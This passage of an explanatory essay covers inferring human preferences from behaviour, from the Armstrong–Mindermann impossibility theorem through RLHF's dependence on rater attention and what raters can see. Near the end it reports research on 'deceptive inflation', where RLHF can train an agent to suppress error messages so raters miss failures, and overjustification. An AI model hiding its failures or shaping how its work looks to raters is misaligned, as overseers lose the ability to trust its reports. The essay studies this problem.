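The best total under −R is minus the worst total under R. The right-hand side is therefore the best possible total under R minus the worst, which is the most regret that any policy could have under R. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of that or more. Taking the R for which the gap is widest gives the bound:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

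Suppose the assistant orders Alice's breakfast, and the right order is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it always orders the pastry and she doesn't want it, its regret is 2 a day, which is the maximum. If it tosses a coin each morning, its expected regret is 1 whichever breakfast she prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar example, in which an agent can do no better than alternate between two states and lose half the attainable value.

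Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", but the bound guarantees only half the maximum, which is exactly what the coin achieves. An assistant that confidently adopts the opposite of the person's true preferences can still incur the maximum regret.

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every possible error leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. The same is true of allowing every possible planner. Both results matter in practice only if they still hold when the possibilities are reasonably restricted.

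### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer simple explanations in such cases. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and a scientist draws a smooth one. An assistant could similarly give more complex decompositions lower prior probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. In the standard prior of this kind, each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

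No decomposition (p, R) of Alice's policy π can be much shorter than the policy itself, because adding the short instruction "run p on R" to a program for (p, R) produces π. So although the indifferent planner has to contain the whole policy, which presumably takes a very long program, this does not put it at a large disadvantage under the prior.

The degenerate pairs are barely longer. A few instructions turn a program for π into a planner that ignores its input, or into a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take. The greedy planner only has to find the largest number in a list, which takes a short loop in most programming languages. If (p, R) is the simplest decomposition there is, then

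K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for some small constant c, and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For any decomposition, K(−p, −R) also lies within c of K(p, R), because negating both parts takes very little code.

A small difference in program length can still matter, because ten extra bits would make the mirror image about a thousand times less probable than the original. But which of the two is longer depends on how one writes the program. A programmer can describe Alice as maximising rewards or as minimising penalties in roughly the same amount of code. These descriptions are mirror images, and both predict her behaviour correctly, but an assistant would harm her if it tried to maximise the penalties on her behalf.

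Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations that build the degenerate pairs are short. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. A language with short built-in terms for temptation and regret might well give the right account of Alice a shorter description than its rivals, but its designer would first have to decide what counts as temptation.

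Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

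### Is the truth more complex?

The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a decomposition can be. A simplicity prior would favour them only if the reasonable decomposition, meaning the one that matches human judgements about when people are rational, is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. Their argument is mostly qualitative, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the original problem.

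They first argue that a reasonable decomposition contains a great deal of detail about bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to specify how large the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. In general, it has to imply how far a person falls short of her own preferences in every state. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

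They also argue that the policy does not contain this detail, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long searched, without success, for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour.

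This argument is weaker than the theorem. Alice's behaviour is very complex, so a reasonable decomposition may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. If her brain works by passing wants through habits and biases, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program and add something to it.

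A defender of the conjecture can reply that the reasonable decomposition has to produce both her policy and a map of her mistakes, so it must be longer than the policy alone unless some short rule derives the map from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but one may still exist. The result about mirror images does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable decomposition is the simplest of all, its mirror image is almost as simple.

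### Unlimited data

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, and hard even for a simple person in a toy universe.

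Christiano argues that better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Machine learning usually improves a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Alice would only do what Alice does. To choose better than she does, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. That depends on the error model, the part of its model of her that describes her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, and we can't check that we have the right one by testing how well it predicts behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

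Asking Alice what she wants does not solve the problem, because the table already includes everything she would say in reply. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the point to the policies of all human beings and everything they have written. An observer can treat each sentence as one more action, as we often do with a dishonest politician's speech. The assistant can treat "I want to eat less sugar" as evidence of Alice's preferences only if it assumes something about when she means what she says.

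People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. The theorem shows that knowledge of what people want has to come partly from somewhere other than behaviour. Armstrong rejects the radically sceptical reading, that nobody can know what anyone wants.

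### Evidence from the brain and from evolution

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the brain helps. A different Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only two tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. She may instead be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Both motives explain the call, but they correspond to exactly opposite rewards.

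If this Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the authors point out that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain's variables aren't labelled. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Armstrong's post, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless we also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's preferences.

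Neuroscience suggests different places to look for such a function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a mostly hardwired steering system that sets the brain's goals and reward signals, separate from the system that learns. The reward function might be found in this steering system. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a speculative essay, instead describes human values as mainly concepts that people learn through language, with low-level reward signals only helping to connect them with behaviour. *Human preferences as RL critic values* locates preferences in the brain's running estimate of future reward. One commenter accepted that this may be an estimate of how good things are according to the person at that moment, but thought it surprisingly unhelpful for aligning AI.

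These proposals could imply different breakfasts for Alice, because her steering system may reward sugar while her learned concept of health counts against it. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, observes that people value things in many different ways and asks which of these an AI should take as its target. A sufficiently good brain scan might show the assistant all of them, but it would not determine which one the assistant should target.

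We might instead use evolution to work out what the brain is for. Some researchers explain apparent biases as efficient uses of limited computing power in the environments where our ancestors lived, which could give the assistant a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they do not. Christiano likewise argues that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", which is not what we want an AI to pursue for us. An assistant that took this approach might treat Alice's sweet tooth as a sound strategy for collecting calories and order her two pastries. Natural selection can't rule out her mirror image either, because it acts on behaviour, and the two behave identically.

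### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. Hume argued that facts about what is do not imply anything about what ought to be without some further assumption. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". This comparison is only partly right, because "what Alice prefers" can mean two things.

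Alice's "preference" can refer to a psychological state that helps to cause her behaviour. In slides on reward and value, de Font Reaulx defines "basic value" as a quantity in the mind that drives motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and we can explain his psychology completely even if nothing in the world is holy. In this sense, Alice's preference is an ordinary fact. It also has a definite sign, because a quantity that drove her towards pastry more strongly as it fell would be a value with its sign reversed. The mirror-image theory of her psychology is therefore false, even though her purchases cannot refute it.

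Behaviour often fails to determine even plainly descriptive psychological facts, such as what an agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can infer about the beliefs of a competent agent that chooses optimally by its own lights. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how its two treatments affect patients, and the observer wants to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure has been altered by another drug. The data are consistent with the AI expecting a difference in benefit between the treatments of anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which it would choose. The observer is trying to infer one descriptive fact from others. Much of what Armstrong and Mindermann prove also concerns inferences of this kind, and evidence other than behaviour could in principle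 help with them.

"What Alice prefers" can also refer to the wants that remain once we set aside her mistakes, which is closer to what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by a reasonable decomposition. Even if neuroscientists could explain exactly how her appetite on Monday morning overcomes the plan she made on Sunday evening, the assistant would still have to decide whether the appetite belongs in the reward function or in the planner. Armstrong has argued that even the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, so we may not be able to tell from a disposition's form where it belongs. Christiano suspects we will eventually learn from cognitive science that the question was not well defined.

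Here the comparison with Hume holds, because calling something a mistake applies a standard that doesn't follow from the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's "normative assumptions" include both beliefs about which reward functions are more likely, which can be true or false of Alice, and views about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which are standards for judging her. The assistant can look for evidence that she is not her own mirror image, but it can't discover in the same way that her appetite on Monday is a lapse and her plan on Sunday is not.

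## Assumptions and extra data that make preferences recoverable

The impossibility theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour and assumes nothing about how people err. Researchers have proposed several ways to add assumptions or new kinds of data. Some of these assumptions are claims about Alice that evidence could support or refute, but others define what counts as a mistake, so nothing she does could show them to be false.

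### Watching someone whose goal is known

One way to learn how a person errs is to watch them pursue a goal that the observer already knows. Suppose two stalls sell the same pastry, one for €3 and the other for €4, and the assistant assumes that Alice would rather pay less. She goes to the cheaper stall 88% of the time, which is log-odds of 2, so her inverse temperature is 2 per euro. At her usual bakery she buys 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1, so having the pastry must be worth 50 cents more to her than keeping the money. This resolves two ambiguities, because Alice's mirror image would have favoured the more expensive stall, and the euro gives her rewards a unit.

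Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do this without specifying in advance what errors people make. They simulated people with different flaws crossing a grid of good and bad squares. Some were overconfident that their moves would succeed, some could see only a few steps ahead, and others gave too much weight to immediate rewards. A naive person of this last type sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way and stays there. A sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it.

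The learner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The researchers first trained it on tasks with known rewards until it behaved as the simulated person did. They then froze the network and, in new tasks, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. This works only if the person plans the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption also doesn't rule out the opposite rewards combined with an opposite way of planning. Knowing some of the rewards rules this out, as does assuming that people are close to optimal, which the researchers tried as an alternative.

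Learning a person's flaws gave better rewards than assuming the wrong flaw, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the gain. Better networks could reverse that, but they would not help if a person's errors differ between tasks, as Alice's probably do. Comparing two prices involves no temptation, so the assistant would learn how carelessly she shops but not why she gives in at the counter.

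Economists have used known goals to infer beliefs instead of biases. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. They use the directions in which players serve to infer how the players believe each direction affects their chance of winning. The researchers also have to assume that these beliefs take a simple form, because with ten states of play and two directions, behaviour provides only ten numbers, while a full set of beliefs about which state follows which requires 180. Most economic studies instead assume that people know the true probabilities, and infer the rewards.

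Interviews and prize money are evidence for the assumption that tennis players want to win. But the assumption also determines which serves count as errors. If a player serves gently to rest a sore shoulder, the model can only explain the serve by a mistaken belief about where to serve.

### Decisions with a right answer

An emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that such decisions can reveal how the doctor weighs the two possible errors. Let c be the cost of treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat one who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least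 as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c

A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats everyone whose probability is at least c. An observer who knows each patient's probability can find c by looking for the lowest probability at which the doctor treats.

The number of decisions needed depends on how often patients fall close to that point. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

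m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients around the threshold. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, then p is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. If every case is clear, no amount of data will do, since doctors with very different values of c all treat the patients who are certainly ill and send the others home.

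The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and makes the best decisions possible with that information. An observer who knows this can recompute each patient's probability from those two measurements and find c with the same number of decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the observer can still identify c under a further technical condition, but halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

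Knowing only that the doctor's mistakes are small is much less useful. Laidlaw and Russell show that this assumption leaves c unidentified even with unlimited data. With patients spread evenly, treating from a threshold of t instead of c raises the average cost by (t − c)²/2. If the observer allows for an excess cost of up to 0.005, a threshold of 0.4 is consistent with any c from 0.3 to 0.5.

Errors can even help an observer infer what a person values, if the observer understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so their route reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their route shows which one is larger.

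Laidlaw and Russell rule out the mirror image by assuming that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which few people would dispute in a hospital. Their assumption that the doctor uses correct probabilities, at least for the information the doctor considers, is harder to accept. They suggest testing for unfairness by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. But a doctor who halves the probability of a heart attack for uninsured patients and treats at 0.2 or above makes the same decisions as one who estimates correctly and requires 0.4 for those patients. The first doctor underestimates these patients' risk, while the second cares less about them. Treatment records alone can't distinguish the two, but the observer could do so by asking the doctors for their probability estimates.

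Alice's breakfast differs from decisions of this kind because nobody can look up afterwards whether the pastry was the right answer. That is what the assistant is trying to find out.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Some of Alice's choices may be experiments. If she has just moved to the neighbourhood, she might try the bun, the croissant and the apple before settling on a favourite, and an assistant that treats every purchase as a considered choice will misread the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about a person's true rewards when the person is still learning them. One example is someone who watches films from many genres before discovering that they like thrillers.

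The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose first that we know only that Alice has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average gap in reward between her choices and the best single option shrinks to zero. The assistant can then learn her favourite and nothing else. The proof considers a person who chooses the same item, say a croissant, every time. She has no regret if the croissant has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, but also if every item has the same reward. The assistant therefore can't tell whether she loves the croissant or is indifferent between all the items.

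The assistant can learn more if Alice is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates, meaning that she is most likely to choose the item she thinks she likes best but sometimes chooses another. It counts how often she has chosen each item since she arrived, takes the logarithms of those frequencies and divides by her inverse temperature. Her early choices distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the sum of her estimation errors after t mornings is at most √t, for example, the average error is at most 0.1 after 100 mornings and 0.01 after 10,000. At this rate of learning, chance variation in her choices contributes more to the bound on the assistant's error than her mistakes about her own tastes do. The assistant still needs to know her inverse temperature and to fix the added constant by convention.

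These results are theorems and were not tested on human choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits of human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

An assistant can check part of the assumption by seeing whether Alice's choices have stopped drifting, but this doesn't show that she truly prefers what she settled on. Someone who tried cigarettes as a student and now smokes every day has settled too. An observer who treats the early cigarettes as exploration and the later ones as the discovery of a preference is assuming that people settle on what they truly prefer, and many ex-smokers would disagree.

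### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Ex-smokers' views on the matter are a kind of data. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using such judgements to find a minimal set of shared normative assumptions, from which a machine could infer the rest.

Suppose the assistant considers Alice and her mirror image equally likely, and even years of purchases can't distinguish them. Alice then says that buying the pastry was a mistake. If she says this about 80% of the purchases that go against her preferences and about 10% of those that don't, the remark makes the odds that she prefers to go without the pastry eight times higher. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and a second, independent remark raises it to 0.98.

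All of this depends on the 80% and the 10%. Measuring them would require a list of purchases already known to be mistakes. If a person's verdicts were the wrong way round, they would support the opposite conclusion. The assistant can make weaker assumptions about each source if it combines her purchases, her verdicts and her friends' verdicts, because one source may be right where another is wrong. It still has to assume that they are not all wrong in the same direction.

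Psychological research gives some reason to doubt these verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that any account of someone's mistakes also contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture, personality and how the question was put to them, so they don't think we can simply adopt a person's assessment of their own rationality. If the assistant asks Alice at the counter, she may say that the pastry is the sensible choice and the diet was a fad, but on Sunday evening she may say the reverse.

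### Borrowing the judgement of a language model

People have written a great deal about temptation, regret and bad decisions, and a language model trained on that text could supply as many judgements about mistakes as the assistant needs. The assistant could use the language model as its human model. It would describe Alice's morning and ask how likely she is to buy the pastry if she wants it, and how likely she is to buy it if she wants to avoid sugar but is walking past hungry. It would use these answers in place of the Boltzmann formula.

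Suppose the language model outputs 0.9 and 0.6. Each purchase then multiplies the odds that she wants the pastry by 1.5, compared with 2.7 under the Boltzmann formula. An assistant that starts at a probability of 0.2 because of her remark about sugar reaches 0.65 after five purchases, instead of 0.97 under the Boltzmann formula. The assistant is more cautious because the language model accounts for hunger without anyone having to program it in.

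It is hard to establish whether 0.6 is right. A researcher could count how often hungry people who *say* they want less sugar buy pastries, but doing the same for people who *really* want less sugar would require already knowing what they want. Measuring how often the language model agrees with human judges is easier, but full agreement would show that the model reproduces the judges' opinions, including any mistaken ones about Alice. The impossibility theorem covers what people write as well as what they do, but a language model adds a way to separate behaviour that reflects what people want from behaviour that is a mistake, which it gets from the writers of its training text.

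In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can adopt such a division without anyone noticing. In their example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A learner watching a video of this has to decide whether the blow was an action that expresses the pilot's values. If it labels actions with an off-the-shelf program, it adopts whatever that program implies about reflexes, and it can't correct the label later because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

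### How a small error becomes a confident one

Whichever remedy the assistant uses, its human model will be slightly wrong. The proofs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues include an inequality that limits the damage for Boltzmann-rational choice:

largest error in reward ≤ (2 / βκ) × largest error in choice probability

Here β is the inverse temperature and κ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the observed record or under the true reward. An error in the human model shifts the choice probabilities, and the resulting error in the reward is at most proportional to that shift, much as in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But the factor multiplying the shift grows without limit as κ approaches zero, so small errors in the human model can do the most harm when the person almost never chooses some option.

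Suppose that Alice would buy the pastry on 999 mornings out of 1,000, which corresponds to a reward difference of 6.9. The bakery has sold out on 1% of mornings, but the assistant doesn't know this, so it sees her buy on 98.9% of mornings and infers a difference of 4.5. If she were indifferent and bought half the time, the same oversight would change the estimate by only 0.02. Observing more mornings would not correct the larger error, and would make the assistant increasingly certain of 4.5.

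The assistant also can't reliably find a better human model by choosing the one that predicts best. As data accumulate, Bayesian updating concentrates on whichever candidate explanation predicts behaviour best, even if all the candidates are false. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but a small flaw elsewhere in it can cancel that advantage.

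For example, suppose the first model, in which the person enjoys boredom, gives a probability of 0.99 to boring work every day. The second model has the right goal but wrongly includes a 6% chance of a lapse each day, so it gives a probability of 0.94 to what the person actually does. Over a project with 99 days of boring work and one day of something else, the first model fits better, by odds of 1.8 to 1. Over ten such projects, the odds in its favor grow to about 356 to 1.

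Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that correctly understanding someone's goal should also improve other predictions, such as how that person goes about the work. They reply that simpler models have predicted better before. For example, linguists expected sentences to have a tree structure, but the language models that were then best at predicting the next word treated text as a chain.

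They also simulated procrastination, with an agent also called Alice. She has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she waits until the last possible day. Two learners have to infer how much she values having the task done. One assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days without work, it is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. The other allows that she may overvalue the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

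A simple example shows why someone who cares would wait. Suppose the work takes 1 unit of effort and the finished paper brings a reward of 4 two days later. Let effort or reward d days away count for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Working today is worth 4/3 − 1, or 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2, or 0.5, because tomorrow's effort counts for half. She therefore prefers to work tomorrow every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is not doing the work at all. She does it then because 0.33 is better than nothing.

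When the simulated Alice finally does the work, the first learner attributes her behavior on all nine days mostly to noise. Its estimate of how much she values the task returns almost to its starting value, so it has learned hardly anything from the whole period. If something unrelated had kept her from working on the last day, the learner would have kept its wrong estimate with high confidence.

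A learner's errors about what a person knows have similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. The learner could correct this error with ordinary evidence, by asking them or checking whether they had looked up the hours.

### Discovering norms or adopting them

The assistant can check part of what Alice and the language model say about mistakes in the same way. If Alice says she bought the pastry by mistake because she thought it was sugar-free, the assistant can look at the label and what the baker told her. She was wrong about the ingredients whether or not anyone called the purchase a mistake, and anyone who thought she was right about them would be misinformed.

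If Alice says that Monday's appetite was a lapse, the assistant learns that she thinks so. It can learn from a survey or a language model that most of her neighbours agree. These are facts about people's opinions. To act on them, the assistant must also let those opinions decide what goes into her reward function, which means adopting a norm. Her neighbours might change their minds after an argument, but no fact about Alice would show that they had been wrong before.

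The difference matters most where communities disagree, as the American and Indian subjects in Armstrong and Mindermann's example did. Suppose one community admires restraint and another thinks people worry too much about food. Two assistants, each trained on the writing of one community, could watch the same woman buy the same pastry and agree on every prediction, yet order her different breakfasts. The first would treat the purchase as a mistake, while the second would think her mistake was dieting. If nobody chooses between the two views, an assistant will tend to adopt the view of whichever community wrote more of its training text.

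Adopting norms in this way is not necessarily a fault. A friend who picks up Alice's breakfast relies on the same shared assumptions, and Alice would probably find an assistant useless without them. The assistant could also give Alice's verdicts priority over her neighbours', which many people would prefer. But that priority is also a norm, and it must still specify whether her verdict on Sunday evening or her verdict at the counter counts as her own.

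## What ratings of model outputs reveal

Developers who train language models learn about people's preferences largely by asking them to compare the models' outputs. Suppose the company that makes Alice's assistant shows raters two answers to the same request and asks them to pick the better one. The company then trains a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every answer a score. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, the company uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but assumes the same link between choices and rewards.

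If raters split evenly between two answers, the reward model gives both nearly the same score, and more ratings with the same split make those scores more certain. The raters may think the answers are equally good, but they may also have overlooked the difference, had no way to see it, expected different things of the assistant, or disagreed with one another.

### Differences that raters miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes raters with limited attention by a simple formula:

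observed log-odds = default + attention × deliberative difference

The deliberative difference is how much better a rater would judge one answer to be after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number that falls towards zero as the difference gets harder to notice. It has the same role as the inverse temperature, but can vary between pairs of answers. The default covers whatever favours an answer regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen. The formula is motivated by the economics of rational inattention, in which people weigh the effort of finding something out against the benefit of choosing well.

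Log-odds of 0.1 could therefore come from a difference of 0.1 that raters fully noticed, or from a difference of 10 to which they gave an attention weight of 0.01. Xing worries most about large differences that raters barely notice, such as when a fluent answer misleads in one detail, because these are the errors developers want raters to catch.

When raters' attention varies between comparisons, correct choices can produce a wrong ranking. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the answers are about the safe dose of a painkiller. A is long, careful and right. B is short and gives the right dose in its first line. C is a copy of A with a dangerous dose buried in a table. Raters who compare A with C skim two nearly identical texts and hardly notice the error, but when they compare B with C, B's first line makes the error easy to spot.

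| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | Share choosing the better answer | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.33 |

The majority picks the better answer in every comparison. But Bradley–Terry score differences have to add up, so if A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, A should lead C by 0.6. It leads by only 0.1. No scores can match all three results, so the fit spreads the missing 0.5 equally over the three comparisons, about 0.17 each, which puts A below B. B gets the highest score, and the company would train its assistant to prefer B to A, the best answer, even if it collected more ratings.

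Counting majorities would have given the right order here, so a better fitting method could repair this ranking, but Xing's non-identification result applies to every method. Any rewards and any levels of attention can fit the raters' choices, given a suitable default for each pair. The defaults play the same part as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If we assume no defaults, the ratings show which of two answers is better whenever raters don't split evenly, but not by how much, because any rewards in the right order fit the data with suitable levels of attention.

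Low attention is expensive even for a learner that knows its level and faces no defaults. To tell whether an answer is better or worse than another by an amount δ, when attention is β, the learner needs a number of ratings on the order of

1/(β²δ²)

For a δ of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's lower bound is 4 ratings when attention is 1, 325 when it is 0.1, and more than 32,000 when it is 0.01. When attention is zero, no number of ratings is enough.

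Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data set has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing measured how much of the voting pattern was circular, as when A leads B and B leads C, but A doesn't lead C by as much as those two leads imply. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total (in squared log-odds). In simulations where a single set of scores was correct and only chance varied, it averaged 2.5% and was rarely as high as in the real votes (p = 0.008).

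The misfit is small, though. The best single set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and some of that is noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The votes also come from many people and cover many prompts, so disagreement among voters could produce the same pattern, as Xing acknowledges. The study gives good evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but not that the fitted ranking is wrong.

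Researchers could record response times and eye movements as well as choices, as they did for another data set. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some participants were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest. For the same gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same rise as when the bar was a full step closer to the target. However, people may also look longer at the bar they are already inclined to choose.

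Xing recommends that companies record response times when they collect ratings, which would help them spot raters who hardly looked. Response times may not help with the dose in the table, because a rater who reads both texts carefully and misses the error could take as long as one who finds a true tie. In the experiment, by contrast, response times reflected a gap that people could see.

How much attention raters paid is a fact about them. What they would say after a careful look is a modal question, which the company can partly test by giving some raters more time or a tool that highlights where two answers differ. Xing treats a general liking for concise answers as a default, outside the deliberative reward. But a rater might prefer short answers because they save her effort or because she thinks brevity is a virtue, and someone has to decide the normative question of whether either reason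 should count. Xing defines the deliberative reward by the criterion that the principal wants raters to apply, so the definition assumes that decision has already been made.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even attentive raters can't see what a system does off-screen. Language models now run commands and search the web in the background, and users judge them by the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did, guess the rest, and choose based on the reward they expect given that guess.

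One of their examples is an agent that has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 in total, a visible failure to install CUDA is worth −4, and a failure whose error messages the agent has suppressed is worth −5, because people dislike being kept in the dark. The rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks with probability q that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it simply stopped. The silent log therefore looks worth

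−5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 6q

This is better than −4 unless q is above 5/6, meaning that raters are more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Below that threshold, ordinary RLHF, which assumes that raters see everything, will train the agent to hide its errors rather than show them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to look good, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants in order to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if raters' observations depend only on what happened, and RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy has at least one of the two faults.

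A learner could avoid some of this by taking into account what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues show that even a learner that knows both exactly may be unable to work out the reward. Their smallest example has three states, two of which look the same to the rater. Suppose Alice finds either an apple or a pastry on her desk, and can't see whether the assistant bought the pastry or took it from a colleague's order. The apple is worth 0 to her, a bought pastry 2 and a taken one −4. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a pastry was taken, she values the sight of one at

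0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.4

The assistant can learn only the 1.4 average from her ratings. They would fit equally well if a taken pastry were worth 5 to her and a bought one 1, since the average is again 1.4. An assistant that settled on those values would take her colleagues' orders every morning. It might even have done better by ignoring the fact that she sees only part of what it does. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which a learner that wrongly assumes the rater sees everything acts correctly, while one that models the rater's partial view can pick a reward function that fits the ratings but leads to a bad action.

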